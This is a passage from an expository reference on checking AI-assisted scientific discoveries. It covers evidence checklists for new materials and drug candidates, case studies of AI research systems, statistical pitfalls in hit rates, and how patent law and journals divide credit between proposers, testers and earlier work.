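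They also summarise earlier tests, including those by Gautier, Narayan, Prein and their colleagues. The success rates vary widely, partly because the teams counted different things.

| Test | Targets | Made | What the count means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gautier and colleagues | 16 | 15 | Ordered as predicted, with no earlier report |
| Narayan and colleagues | 15 | 0 | None of the predicted compounds formed |
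| Prein and colleagues | 16 | 7 | Six of the seven had earlier reports |
| A-Lab, corrected | 57 | 36 | Includes disordered versions and known compounds |
| Di Gianluca and colleagues | 34 | 8 | Ordered, but only three wholly new |

Gautier and colleagues worked within a single family of compounds that chemists understand well, and most of their targets were far below the hull. Di Gianluca and colleagues see a similar pattern in their own results. Eleven of their targets had a low predicted chance of disorder, lay below the hull in one of the main databases and passed a calculation of whether the crystal would hold together when its atoms vibrate. Eight of those 11 formed, and none of the other 23 did. The pattern was found in the same 34 results it explains, so it needs to be tested on new targets. If it holds up, researchers could use it to filter candidates without new DFT calculations.

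### A checklist for a claimed new material

An overseer can ask for five things before accepting that a laboratory has made a new crystal.

1. **A second kind of measurement.** Iron and cobalt differ by one electron, so X-rays barely distinguish them. In two of Di Gianluca and colleagues' samples, the peaks that would show whether iron and cobalt were ordered would have at most 0.04% of the strongest peak's intensity. Neutrons scatter off nuclei and can often separate such neighbours. Chemical analysis can confirm the proportions of the elements, but it averages over everything in the sample, so the sample has to be nearly pure. The A-Lab's threshold of 50% is too low for that.

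2. **A literature search that goes beyond database labels.** Di Gianluca and colleagues discovered their three known compounds only in a late, more thorough search. One of them, YSnCu, was in the ICSD, yet the Materials Project labelled it "theoretical", the same label that the A-Lab team had used to select its targets. The search should also cover structures, because a new formula may have an old structure. Zhang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *New Crystal Structures Hide in Plain Sight*, compared the geometry of a new crystal with the entries in two large databases on an ordinary desktop computer. Databases contain errors as well. Zhang and colleagues found that the published structure of a related compound, LuNiSn₄, was wrong and that the mistake had spread to several similar entries in the Materials Project.

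3. **A test for disorder, before and after synthesis.** *Atomistic Modeling of Chemical Disorder in Materials* (2026) proposes using models like Jakob and colleagues' to decide which ordered predictions need closer study. In Di Gianluca and colleagues' experiment, none of the 14 targets with a predicted chance of disorder above 50% formed as predicted. After synthesis, the laboratory should fit both an ordered and a disordered model to the data, and report a tie as a tie.

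4. **A human reading of a random sample of results.** The A-Lab's team has since developed software that flags ambiguous patterns for an expert, as Dairaghi reports. This helps only when the software recognises that it is unsure, so the expert should also read some patterns that it considered clear. If one identification in ten is doubtful, as in the A-Lab's reanalysis, reading 20 at random gives an 88% chance of finding at least one. The reader should preferably come from outside the team.

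5. **A count of failures.** The A-Lab team published its failures, including 17 targets that it never made, and traced some of them to errors in the calculated energies. Only 30% of its recipes worked. Such counts let an overseer estimate the price of the next discovery. Di Gianluca and colleagues attempted about 11 compounds for each one that was wholly new, and would have put the figure at about four if they had stopped at the X-ray patterns and skipped the second literature search.

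## Confirming a biological hypothesis, protein or drug candidate

A chemist who has made a predicted crystal and identified it by two methods has nearly finished confirming it, but an equally solid result in biology usually confirms only one of several claims. To show that a molecule treats a disease, researchers have to test separately whether it reaches its target, changes what the target does, helps a whole organ without harming the rest of the body, and finally helps patients.

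| Test | What a pass shows | What often goes wrong next | Rough time and cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding | The molecule attaches to its target | It doesn't change what the target does, or can't get into a cell | Days to weeks; a few dollars per compound in a large screen, much more for a careful measurement |
| Activity in cells | It changes something in living cells | Healthy cells suffer too, or the effect disappears in tissue | Days to weeks; hundreds to thousands of dollars per compound |
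| Effect in lab-grown tissue or animals | It works where several kinds of cell interact | The human body handles the drug differently, or the model doesn't resemble the disease | Weeks to months; tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars per study |
| Safety in people (phase I) | A small group tolerates it | It doesn't help patients | Months to more than a year; $1.4 million to $6.6 million |
| Benefit in a controlled trial (phases II and III) | Patients who take it do better than those who don't | Rare harms, or a weaker effect in ordinary use | Years; $7 million to $20 million for phase II, $12 million to $53 million for phase III |

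The laboratory costs are order-of-magnitude estimates. The trial costs are averages for different areas of medicine from *Key cost drivers of pharmaceutical clinical trials in the United States* (Sertkaya, Wong and colleagues, 2016), so today's prices are higher.

Drugs are least likely to get through phase II. According to BIO, the US biotechnology trade association, 52% of drugs that entered phase I between 2011 and 2020 went on to phase II, but only 29% of those in phase II went on to phase III. About 8% of the drugs that started phase I won approval. As with galantamine, even after a laboratory independently confirms that a molecule works in cells, its effect in patients is still only a reasoned prediction.

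### Why a protein that binds may do nothing

In *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (November 2026), OpenAI reported laboratory tests of proteins designed by its general-purpose models. Specialised biology models helped supply sequences and choose candidates, and the proteins showed evidence of binding across five targets. About 11% of the designs bound, according to *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets* (2026), a UA.News summary of a Nature news report. That rate is a real achievement because a protein picked at random will almost never bind to a chosen target.

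Binding alone does not show that a protein will work as a drug. A protein that attaches to a receptor may block it, switch it on or leave it working as before, depending on where it attaches. Amgen's roadmap for PCSK9 antibodies included separate tests for binding and blocking for this reason. A design that passes both tests could still bind to other proteins, provoke the immune system or leave the bloodstream within minutes.

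How much a binding test confirms depends on the candidate's intended use. In a diagnostic kit that has to capture a protein from a blood sample, binding is most of what the molecule needs to do. For a drug, an overseer should ask for a test of function next. If the drug targets PCSK9, that would mean checking whether liver cells remove more LDL cholesterol as the dose rises.

### Leukaemia drugs in a dish

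Researchers have tested hypotheses from Google's Co-Scientist in the laboratory on three biomedical problems. The first was acute myeloid leukaemia, a fast-growing blood cancer. Gottweis and colleagues restricted the system to about 2,300 approved drugs, reasoning that their safety in people is already known.

Specialists picked five drugs from its top 30. Binimetinib, pacritinib and cerivastatin stopped leukaemia cells from growing, but pravastatin and dimethyl fumarate did not. Binimetinib was the most impressive because it worked at very low concentrations in most of the leukaemia cell lines and affected a non-leukaemic line only at much higher ones.

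But doctors had already tried binimetinib on leukaemia patients, and a phase II trial found limited benefit in those whose cancer had returned or resisted treatment. Co-Scientist proposed giving it to newly diagnosed patients instead, which is reasonable but unconfirmed. In a later analysis, the system suggested the drug for frail patients who had already had many treatments, because it avoids a dangerous interaction with common antifungal drugs. Those patients seem similar to the ones who benefited little in the trial.

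Cerivastatin's maker withdrew the approved drug in 2001 after patients died from muscle breakdown. Past approval is useful evidence about safety, but an overseer has to check what happened afterwards.

The second round tested originality harder, because Gottweis and colleagues asked for candidates with no earlier laboratory evidence against this leukaemia. Experts chose three from the top of the list, and one, KIRA6, worked. The table shows how much KIRA6 it took to produce half the maximum effect in each cell line, so a lower number means a stronger effect.

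| Cell line | Concentration (nanomolar) |
|---|---|
| KG-1a, leukaemia | 10 |
| NOMO-1, leukaemia | 144 |
| TK6, non-leukaemic control | 180 |
| HL-60, leukaemia | 870 |
| MOLM-13, leukaemia | 1,750 |

Gottweis and colleagues emphasise the 18-fold gap between KG-1a and the control, which could allow a dose that kills the cancer and spares other cells. But a dose strong enough for HL-60 or MOLM-13 would harm the control cells more than the cancer. If KIRA6 proves useful against leukaemia, it will probably be for patients whose cells resemble KG-1a, and one cell line is weak evidence for that.

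Gottweis and colleagues also tested seven drug combinations. The drugs mostly reinforced each other in MOLM-13 cells but sometimes worked against each other in KG-1a cells. The researchers acknowledge that all of this is a viability check and can't show how the body would absorb a drug or how a tumour's surroundings would affect it.

### Liver scarring: two out of three against none out of two

The most quoted comparison between an AI system and a scientist comes from the second problem, liver fibrosis, in which scar tissue builds up after long-term injury. In *AI‐Assisted Drug Re‐Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis*, Guan, Cui and colleagues (2025) asked Co-Scientist which changes in how cells package and mark their DNA (epigenomic changes) might drive the scarring. It suggested blocking three kinds of protein. Gary Peltz of Stanford, the study's senior scientist, picked two others after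 reading the literature.

| Target | Chosen by | Drugs tested | Reduced scarring? |
|---|---|---|---|
| HDAC | Co-Scientist | 1 (vorinostat) | Yes |
| BRD4 | Co-Scientist | 3 | Yes, all three |
| DNMT1 | Co-Scientist | 1 | No, and it was toxic |
| EZH2 | Peltz | 1 | No |
| SMARCA2/4 | Peltz | 1 | No |

Google DeepMind describes this as three drugs against two, but the two sides chose targets, and the AI's side had five drugs while the expert's had two. The extra drugs did not affect the count of targets because all three BRD4 drugs worked, but they would have mattered if only one had worked.

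The small sample is a bigger weakness. If two of these five targets would have worked no matter who picked them, randomly assigning three targets to the AI and two to Peltz would give the AI both working targets three times in ten. The comparison also covers only one scientist on one day, and Peltz both chose the expert's targets and helped run the study.

The AI also had a starting point, because the researchers had already chosen the epigenomic angle. Peltz told PsyPost, for *Google's AI co-scientist just solved a biological mystery*, that the AI's answer came from a single prompt. There was also earlier evidence for BRD4, one of the AI's targets. The 2015 paper *BRD4 is a novel therapeutic target for liver fibrosis* had reported that JQ1, one of the three BRD4 drugs in the new study, reduced scarring in mice.

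The test used organoids, tiny pieces of liver tissue grown from human stem cells. They are a better model than a layer of identical cells because they contain bile ducts and several cell types and form thick collagen fibres. The researchers added each drug at the same time as TGFβ, a signalling protein that triggers scarring, and measured the collagen-producing cells over the following days. Passing this test therefore shows that a drug can prevent new scarring, but not that it can remove the scars most patients already have when they see a doctor.

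The expert's failures are hard to interpret for a related reason. Peltz chose EZH2 because blocking it had reduced fibrosis in two mouse models. Either the mouse results were misleading or the organoids missed a real effect. Guan and colleagues argue that poor models are the main reason so few treatments exist, and they may well be right that their own model is better. But when a drug works in one model and fails in another, only tests in patients can show which result is right.

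Vorinostat is the most promising result because US regulators have already approved it for a cancer. The drug reduced TGFβ's changes to the structure of the cells' DNA packaging by 91%, but this headline figure is not a measure of scarring.

### The bacterial hypothesis and what was already public

The third problem had a known answer. José Penadés and colleagues at Imperial College London study stretches of bacterial DNA called cf-PICIs, which can carry genes for antibiotic resistance. These elements travel with the help of phages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. A phage has a shell called a capsid, which holds its DNA, and a tail, which attaches to a bacterium and injects the DNA. The tail largely determines which species the phage can infect.

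The team had found nearly identical cf-PICIs in distantly related bacteria and wanted to know how they got there. Its experiments showed that the elements release capsids without tails, which then pick up tails from phages that infect other species. Before the result was public, the team put the question to Co-Scientist, which answered in two days. Gottweis, Penades and colleagues (2025) report in *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer* that the first of its five leading hypotheses matched the finding.

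A good deal of it was already in print. In January 2023, Alqurainy, Miguel-Romero and colleagues, in *A widespread family of phage-inducible chromosomal islands only steals bacteriophage tails*, had reported three facts:

- cf-PICIs make their own capsids, unlike the related elements known at the time.
- The only parts they need from a phage are its tails.
- They occur in very different kinds of bacteria.

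A commentary in the same issue, *PICI thieves* by Schmidt, Faith and Secor (2023), repeated the point that PICIs steal phage tails. No one had yet published that the tails could come from phages of a different species, or that the capsids could pick them up after leaving the cell.

That last step matters because it explains the spread, but it is a fairly short step for a reader who knows that the elements need only a tail and that tails determine which species a phage can enter. He, Patkowski and colleagues (2025) say in *Chimeric infective particles expand species boundaries in phage-inducible chromosomal island mobilization* that their earlier findings led them to the same hypothesis before they ran the experiments.

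The prompt narrowed the search further. *A new AI can generate correct hypotheses* (Horizons, 2025) reports that the system received the research question, the paper's introduction and its reference list. An introduction shows which facts its authors consider relevant, and identifying those facts is often a large part of the work of finding a hypothesis. In the same article, Maria Liakata, a professor of natural language processing, called the study "more of a showcase paper".

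I think the fairest reading is that Co-Scientist made a good inference from well-chosen material. Such inferences are useful, and scientists have long known that they can go unnoticed in the literature. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, recalls that Don Swanson linked fish oil to Raynaud's syndrome, a circulation disorder, in 1986 by connecting papers that nobody had read together. The popular comparison of Co-Scientist's two days with the laboratory's ten years is much less fair, because the ten years included discovering the elements and doing the experiments, and the AI began with the published part of that work. Its answer was a reasoned prediction, and only the laboratory had experimental results.

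### Robin: one drug, two very different measurements

Robin is a set of AI agents from FutureHouse, a research organisation. It reads papers, proposes experiments and analyses the data, while people do the lab work. Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025) used it to look for drugs to treat dry age-related macular degeneration, a major cause of blindness.

In this disease, cells behind the retina become worse at clearing away debris. Robin considered ten possible mechanisms and chose to boost this clearance. It then proposed and ranked 30 drugs, and the researchers tested the top five. One of them, Y-27632, helped the cells take up more material, an effect reported in an earlier paper that Robin's literature search had found. The researchers then tested ten more drugs from a second round of proposals. Ripasudil, a glaucoma drug approved in Japan, increased uptake more than Y-27632 had.

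Ripasudil raised uptake 7.5-fold in Robin's analysis but only 1.75-fold in a human analysis of the same experiment. Both show an increase, so the direction of the effect looks sound, but the size matters to anyone deciding whether to fund the next study. The results differ partly because the instrument records signals from thousands of cells, and the analyst has to decide which signals come from single living cells and which to discard.

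Robin can run the same analysis ten times and look for a consensus. This reduces the effect of random differences between runs, but if the runs share a bad assumption, they will agree on the wrong number. An overseer should ask for the raw data and a second analysis by someone who hasn't seen the first.

Robin had suggested feeding the cells fragments of light-sensing retinal cells, the debris they clear in the eye, but the laboratory used fluorescent beads because they were available. A drug that makes cells swallow more beads may or may not make them clear more debris.

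The version published in Nature in May 2026 adds tests on primary human retinal cells, according to Ghareeb's announcement, *Robin* (2026). These cells come from donors and resemble cells in the eye more closely than a laboratory cell line does. The published paper, *A multi-agent system for automating scientific discovery* (2026), also makes a more careful claim. The preprint announced "a novel treatment", whereas the published abstract describes "promising therapeutic candidates" with confirmed effects in vitro and names a second drug, KL001. According to Nature Asia, the researchers say that such treatments still need preclinical tests and clinical trials.

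### Kosmos: right about the data, less often about what it means

Kosmos, from FutureHouse's spin-off Edison Scientific, takes a dataset and a goal, spends up to 12 hours analysing the data and reading papers, and then writes a report. In *Kosmos*, Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) had scientists check 102 statements from its reports.

| Type of statement | Checked | Accurate | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
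| Result of a data analysis | 55 | 47 | 85.5% |
| Claim about the literature | 28 | 23 | 82.1% |
| Interpretation that combines evidence | 19 | 11 | 57.9% |
| All | 102 | 81 | 79.4% |

The overall figure of 79% overstates the accuracy of the interpretations, which matter most to a biologist reading such a report. Little more than half of the interpretations checked were right, and because only 19 were checked, the true share could be anywhere from about 34% to 80%.

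Errors also accumulate along an argument. If a conclusion rests on three data analyses and one interpretation, and their errors are unrelated, all four will be right about 36% of the time. Newer models may do better, but interpretation will probably remain harder than analysis, because reviewers can't check an interpretation by rerunning it, as they can an analysis. Someone reviewing a long AI-written report should check the interpretations first.

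### Antibiotics, where the counts are better

Antibiotic research offers a clearer test than most of biology. Researchers can see in about a day whether bacteria grow in a dish containing the drug, and killing bacteria is close to what the drug has to do in a patient.

Stokes, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *A Deep Learning Approach to Antibiotic Discovery*, trained a model on 2,335 molecules with known effects on the bacterium *E. coli*. They used it to rank about 6,100 drugs and drug candidates, then tested the top 99, of which 51 inhibited the bacteria's growth. They also tested the 63 lowest-ranked molecules, and only two inhibited growth. This is the audit of low-ranked candidates recommended in an earlier section, and it is strong evidence that the ranking was informative. One of the hits, halicin, later treated infections in mice.

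That model selected from existing molecules, whereas Krishnan, Anahtar and colleagues (2025) used AI models to design new ones in *A generative deep learning approach to de novo antibiotic design*.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Molecules designed by computer | More than 36 million |
| Made and tested | 24 |
| Active against bacteria | 7 |
| Effective in mice | 2 |

Computer filters removed nearly all the designs before any biological testing, and chemists could make only some of the shortlisted ones. Seven successes out of 24 is a very good rate for new antibiotics, but it applies only to molecules that passed the filters and could be made. It can't be used to estimate the success rate among the other 36 million. Both leads still face the usual obstacles, including toxicity at the doses people would need and bacteria that evolve resistance.

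### What has happened in patients

The best-known clinical result is for rentosertib, a drug candidate for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, which scars the lungs and usually gets worse. Insilico Medicine used AI both to choose the target, a protein called TNIK, and to design the molecule.

*A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports a phase IIa trial in which 71 patients took one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks. The trial's main purpose was to measure safety. Across the three doses, between 72% and 83% of patients had an adverse event, compared with 71% on the placebo. Liver problems and diarrhoea were the most common reasons for stopping treatment.

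The trial also measured how much air patients could breathe out. This rose by an average of 98 millilitres in the 18 patients who took the highest daily dose all at once, and fell by an average of 20 in the 17 on the placebo. The difference of about 119 millilitres would matter to patients if it lasted. But from the published ranges, I calculate a 95% confidence interval for the difference of roughly −10 to +250 millilitres, so chance could explain it. The best result from three doses also tends to overstate the true effect. Rentosertib has gone further than anything else in this section, but a longer and larger trial would have to confirm the encouraging evidence of benefit.

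*How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga, Ayers and colleagues, 2024) counts the trials of drugs from companies built around AI that were completed by the end of 2023.

| Phase | Completed | Successful | Plausible range | Industry rate, 2011–2020 (BIO) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 24 | 21 (88%) | 68% to 97% | 52% |
| II | 10 | 4 (40%) | 12% to 74% | 29% |

The phase I result looks like a real difference, and AI plausibly helps chemists avoid molecules that are toxic or poorly absorbed by the body. In phase II, where a drug first has to show that it helps, ten trials are too few to distinguish a better success rate from an ordinary one. Reliably distinguishing a 40% success rate from a 29% one would take about 140 completed trials.

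Even the phase I figure depends on the comparison group. The AI group mixes newly designed molecules with repurposed drugs, which have often already passed safety tests. Some drugs in the group act on targets that other medicines have already shown to be safe. A small company with one product has a strong incentive to call its phase I trial a success and continue, whereas a large one may drop a safe drug because a rival is ahead, which counts as a failure to advance in BIO's figure.

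A fairer comparison would match each AI-discovered drug with conventional drugs that were aimed at the same disease, had an equally well-known target, and entered trials in the same years at companies of similar size. Whoever does the matching should finish it before looking at the outcomes. They should also define "AI-discovered" in advance, because otherwise companies can apply the label generously to successes and quietly remove it from failures.

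### Why the success rates can't be lined up

Ranking these systems by hit rate would be meaningless, because stopping a cancer cell line with an approved drug is much easier than designing a new protein that binds. The hit rates were 60% for Co-Scientist's first leukaemia drugs, 52% for the halicin model, 29% for invented antibiotics and 11% for OpenAI's proteins.

The sample sizes also differ. Three successes in five tests are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from 15% to 95%, while the halicin model's 51 successes in 99 tests are consistent with a rate of about 41% to 62%.

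In most of these cases people also chose what to test. The oncologists who cut 30 leukaemia drugs to five looked for drugs that act on several pathways known to matter in relapse. Their choices may have raised or lowered the success rate. Testing five drugs drawn at random from the same 30 would have shown how much the oncologists added. The lack of tests on lower-ranked drugs also matters, because many drugs will stop cells from growing in a dish at a high enough dose.

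Failures are the hardest thing to see. By February 2025 users had given Co-Scientist 203 research goals, but Gottweis and colleagues describe laboratory work on only three problems. They reasonably chose those three for medical need, but an overseer should still ask whether any other proposals reached a laboratory and what happened to them. Robin produced hypotheses for ten diseases besides the one its makers tested. The gene-transfer question had a known answer. In Imperial College London's *Google's AI co-scientist could enhance research, say Imperial researchers*, Penadés explains that the team deliberately gave the AI questions the team had already explored. One striking match would mean more if it came with a list of the solved but unpublished problems that the system got wrong.

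### What a fair contest would look like

A convincing comparison between AI and expert picks would need many experts and many questions, since two picks from one scientist are weak evidence about experts in general. Each side would get the same brief, the same library of drugs and the same number of picks, and would submit its picks before any testing. A third set of picks, drawn at random from the library, would show how hard the test is. A fourth could come from experts working with the AI, which is how most laboratories would use it.

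Nobody should filter the lists afterwards, except to remove picks that are unsafe or impossible to buy. The organisers should apply the same written rule for removing these to every side, and count the exclusions. Technicians should receive coded samples, test the same number of drugs per target at the same range of doses, and include drugs already known to work or fail to check the assay. The organisers should define a hit in advance, and a second laboratory should repeat the hits with a different method.

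The contest would need to be much larger than the fibrosis study, but not impossibly large. If 40% of the AI's picks work and 20% of the experts' do, about 80 picks per side would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At the running example's $2,000 a test, testing each of these picks once would cost about $320,000, and the random picks and repeat tests would add to that. More picks would be needed if those for the same disease tend to succeed or fail together, so 16 questions with five picks each are better than two questions with 40 each.

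Such a contest would still test candidates only in cells or organoids. To find out whose picks help patients, the organisers would have to follow the winning candidates through years of trials. Since 8% of drugs that enter phase I are approved, most of the winners on both sides would fail.

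## Dividing credit between proposer, tester and earlier work

When one candidate in thousands works, the party that proposed it, the party that paid to test it and anyone who described it years earlier may all claim credit. Patent courts have to settle such claims. In June 2025 the Federal Circuit decided a case in which an untested proposal defeated patents on tested molecules.

### Agilent v. Synthego: the guess that came first

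The case concerned CRISPR, a method of editing genes. A short molecule called a guide RNA leads a protein to a chosen stretch of DNA, and the protein cuts the DNA there. Cells tend to destroy foreign RNA, so chemists modify the guide near its ends to protect it. Agilent's scientists made and tested about 250 modified guides and obtained two patents.

Synthego, a competitor of Agilent, found an earlier patent application that the seed company Pioneer Hi-Bred had abandoned. Four of the RNA sequences it listed had the modifications Agilent claimed. Pioneer had no test results for any of the four, and its examples were prophetic, meaning they described experiments that had not been run. According to Agilent Technologies' *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, the only guides Pioneer reported testing were made from DNA, and they failed. By the petition's count, the application covered 6³⁹ combinations,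 which is over a quadrillion quadrillion.

The patent office's appeal board still cancelled Agilent's claims, and the Federal Circuit agreed. A claim is not new if it covers even one thing that an earlier document described and enabled. Patently-O's *Federal Circuit Clarifies Enablement Standards* (2025) explains why *Amgen* did not help Agilent. A patent has to enable everything it claims because its owner can stop others from using all of it. An earlier document gives nobody that power, so it needs to enable only one example. Under a rule the court took from *Rasmusson*, it also doesn't have to prove that the example works.

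US courts also presume that a published document is enabling. Synthego's *Brief in Opposition* (2026) describes the burden this puts on the patent owner as light. The owner has to offer some serious argument against the document, and the challenger must then prove its case. Agilent replied that the board had in practice made it prove a negative. The board's opinions support both readings. The board wrote that the burden of persuasion never moves to the patent owner, but it also quoted an earlier decision that gives the owner "the burden to prove nonenablement".

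Agilent's strongest complaint, made in its *Reply Brief*, was about hindsight. It argued that the board knew which of Pioneer's sequences worked only because Agilent had done the experiments, and that a patent owner's success should not "retroactively validate" somebody else's guess. This argument is hard to reconcile with the petition, which says that two of the four sequences failed in Agilent's tests and that nobody knows yet whether the other two work.

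Synthego answered that there had been little left to discover. Chemists had used the same modifications for decades to protect RNA in other systems, a laboratory could make a guide in about a day, and 97% of Agilent's own guides showed at least some cutting activity. If nearly every sensible guess works, the first person to test one adds little. But Agilent had picked its 250 guides because they looked promising, so the 97% doesn't show how many of the rest of Pioneer's quadrillions of candidates would work. Synthego's argument supports the court's result for a few familiar modifications, but it would not support the same result for a list in which one entry in a thousand works.

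On 30 March 2026, the US Supreme Court declined to hear the case, according to Mealey's report *Supreme Court Rejects Cert Bid For CRISPR Patent Validity Ruling* (2026). That leaves the ruling in place without endorsing its reasoning. Agilent lost its patents, Pioneer gained nothing, and anyone may now use the modifications. Patent law can establish that the tester was not first without rewarding whoever was, but an overseer dividing credit still has to decide what each of them contributed.

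### When a machine writes the earlier document

Agilent Technologies asked the Supreme Court to imagine an AI system that lists every compound chemists can make and labels them all "cancer-curing". In this hypothetical, a company spends a fortune years later showing that one of the compounds does treat cancer, and a competitor uses the list to cancel the company's patent. A post on the patent law blog Patently-O also argues that the decision Agilent was challenging helps anyone who wants to flood a field with AI-generated prior art, because it lets untested predictions count fully as prior art.

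A published list could block a patent claim to a compound itself, but less easily than the example suggests. The list would have to let a chemist make the compound, and people in the field would have to be able to find it with reasonable effort. But AI can write synthesis instructions as easily as lists, and search engines can index both. Tomašev and colleagues expect that if companies can't protect what they test, private funding for expensive trials will fall and more findings will be kept as trade secrets.

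In April 2024 the USPTO asked for comments on how AI-generated material should affect prior art, and whether Congress should change the law. Agilent Technologies quotes several replies. The drug company Novartis wrote that speculative or unworkable disclosures, perhaps including huge machine-made lists of compounds, should not invalidate patents. The American Intellectual Property Law Association worried that applicants might have to disprove large numbers of documents one by one. IBM wanted to end the presumption of enablement for documents that examiners cite, whether a person or a machine wrote them.

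Nearly two years later, Synthego was still citing the request as a reason for the Supreme Court to wait, but could not point to any new rule that had resulted from the request.

A narrower reform would remove the presumption only for AI text that no person has reviewed. It would be hard to enforce, since nobody can tell from a document whether a person checked it, and a company trying to block its rivals' patents could add an employee's name. It would also deny the presumption to good machine-written instructions. IBM's version avoids having to identify AI text but is open to Synthego's objection that challengers would need expensive expert evidence for every document, including the many that nobody seriously doubts.

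A rule about content would be easier to apply. Courts could presume that an entry is enabling if the document explains how to make it and gives a checkable reason to expect the effect, which is roughly this reference's definition of a reasoned prediction. A bare list of "cancer-curing" compounds would not qualify, but Pioneer's four sequences might, since the application explained why the modifications should protect a guide.

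### An idea can be complete before anyone knows it works

Patent law separates thinking of an invention from showing that it works. Conception means forming a definite and permanent idea of the complete invention, specific enough for a skilled person to carry out without extensive research. Reduction to practice means making the invention and finding that it works, or filing a patent application that explains how a skilled person can make and use it. Only people who contribute to the conception are inventors.

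In *Burroughs Wellcome v. Barr* (1994), the Federal Circuit considered whether scientists who tested a drug were joint inventors of its use. The drug was AZT, the HIV drug from the Canadian case on sound prediction. Burroughs Wellcome's scientists had decided to use AZT against HIV and had drafted a patent application before they heard how it performed on the virus in human cells. Scientists at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) ran that test. Barr, which wanted to sell a generic version, argued that the NIH scientists were joint inventors because nobody knew the drug would work until they tested it.

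The court disagreed on five of the six patents because the company's scientists already had the whole idea and the test confirmed it. It sent the sixth back for trial. In Canada, the same test supplied the factual basis that made the prediction sound. A test can therefore be essential to a claim without making the tester an inventor, so scientists have good reason not to use inventorship as their measure of credit.

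With AI, it may be hard to find anyone who conceived the invention. A chemist who asks for "a molecule that blocks this enzyme" has a goal, but no definite idea of any molecule. *Inventorship in AI-Assisted Inventions* (Shchetynin, Usta and Khan, 2026) describes how US guidance has changed. In its 2024 guidance, the USPTO used a test that courts apply to joint inventors to judge a person's contribution. The office withdrew that guidance in November 2025, reasoning that the test compares people with each other and doesn't apply to a tool. Only people can be inventors, and they may use AI much as they use "the services, ideas, and aid of others".

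That settles who can be named as the inventor, but not how much that person must have contributed. Shchetynin and colleagues point out that there is little case law on this and that most countries don't require applicants to say how they arrived at an invention. Unlike a human colleague left off a patent, an AI system can't go to court, so an exaggerated human contribution may go unnoticed unless a competitor has a reason to look for it.

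Journals similarly do not accept AI systems as authors, because the systems cannot take responsibility for the work. Tomašev and colleagues accept this rule but say that it fails to recognise newer human roles, such as setting an AI system's constraints or supervising it. They would record these contributions in a machine-readable form, which could also show when a person did very little.

### Finding out whether a discovery is a rediscovery

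An AI system can arrive at a known result by reading the earlier paper during the task, recalling it from training, or working the answer out independently. Logs can show whether the system read the paper during the task, if they record every document it opened. Distinguishing recall from reasoning is much harder because the output may look the same. The cleanest test is to give the question to a model whose training ended before the earlier paper appeared, but laboratories often have no suitable model.

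The earlier authors have priority in all three cases. But a fresh derivation is evidence that the system can solve such problems, while a remembered one shows mainly that its training covered a wide range of literature.

An overseer can also estimate how many precedents a search has missed. Suppose two people search separately for earlier versions of the same 100 candidates. Each finds 30, and 20 are on both lists. Each has found two thirds of the other's precedents, which suggests their 30 are about two thirds of the total, or 45. They have found 40 between them, so they have missed about five. If both used the same search engine, the true number is probably higher, because they will have missed the same papers.

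### The Erdős problems as a working classification

In October 2025 an OpenAI executive posted that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems. The model had found existing solutions in published papers, which was useful but was not the same as solving the problems. Thomas Bloom, whose website listed the problems as "open", explained that the label meant only that he did not know of a solution, and the executive withdrew the post.

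Terence Tao and other mathematicians keep a public record of AI contributions to these problems, sorted by kind of work. The table simplifies the record's categories and adds a suggestion for dividing credit in each.

| What the AI did | Who should get the main credit |
|---|---|
| Produced a solution, with no earlier one found | The people who ran the system, provisionally |
| Produced a solution that turned out to be in the literature | The earlier authors |
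| Solved the problem together with people | The people, with the AI's part described |
| Found an existing solution | The earlier authors, with thanks for the search |
| Turned a known proof into formal code | The earlier authors for the proof, and the team for the formal version |

A problem can move from the first row to the second whenever someone finds an old paper, as happened with several that Aletheia solved. An overseer should therefore date every award of credit and say how thorough the literature search was. According to the record, the problems also vary enormously in difficulty and people seldom report failed attempts, so the number of entries in a row is a poor measure of ability.

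### Google DeepMind's proposed market for ideas

In September 2026, Tomašev and colleagues proposed automating much of this accounting. An AI system would register each idea by publishing a hash, a short code computed from the file containing its prompt and experimental plan. This would show that the file existed by that date without revealing its contents. Other AI systems would bet on whether the idea would work, a laboratory could buy the right to test it, and the proposer would receive a royalty if it succeeded. Part of the money would be held back until a randomly chosen independent laboratory had repeated the result.

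The value of some ideas becomes clear only after decades. For these, the paper suggests retroactive rewards based on a record of which later results used which earlier ones. It acknowledges that nobody has an objective way to measure scientific impact and that exact shares of credit may be impossible to compute. It also notes that people might flood the market with ideas just to have a claim on future rewards.

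The plan for negative results is the most useful part of the paper, and it also shows how hard these results are to sell. A buyer can't judge information without seeing it, and after seeing it has no reason to pay. For a failed catalyst, learning that the molecule does not work may be most of what the buyer needs. The paper proposes that laboratories publish hashes of the experiments they have run. If the hash of a planned experiment matches a published one, the planner learns that somebody has tried it and can pay to see what happened.

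Matching experiments by hash works only if everyone describes them identically, because changing one word changes the hash. Hashing also provides only limited secrecy, because a competitor could hash every compound in a public catalogue and see which ones a company had tested.

Paying for failures could tempt a laboratory to run pointless experiments that it expects others to look up, or to invent failures to steer competitors away from a good idea. Tomašev and colleagues would require sellers to put down a deposit and lose it if an audit found pointless experiments or fraud, but they acknowledge that this favours rich institutions. They also warn against treating a failure as final, since a contaminated sample can make a good molecule look useless.

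The proposals are an untested design, and Google DeepMind builds systems that could collect the royalties. An overseer can adopt the simplest parts without setting up a market. Hashing the complete ranked list as one file before testing fixes the date, each candidate's rank and the number of candidates, so the proposer can't later reveal only the winner.

### A ledger for one successful molecule

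In the running example, suppose one molecule passed the filter, ranked in the top half of those that passed, and then passed two tests that use different methods. Each step multiplied the odds that it was real. Counting how many times each step doubled those odds gives a common unit for dividing the credit.

Dividing credit starts with what a chemist could have done without the AI system. Suppose that one molecule in 1,000 from an ordinary library would be real, and that earlier rounds have shown that 20% of the molecules in the top half of the ranking are real.

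| Contribution | Odds of being real afterwards | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary library | 1 to 999 | Starting point |
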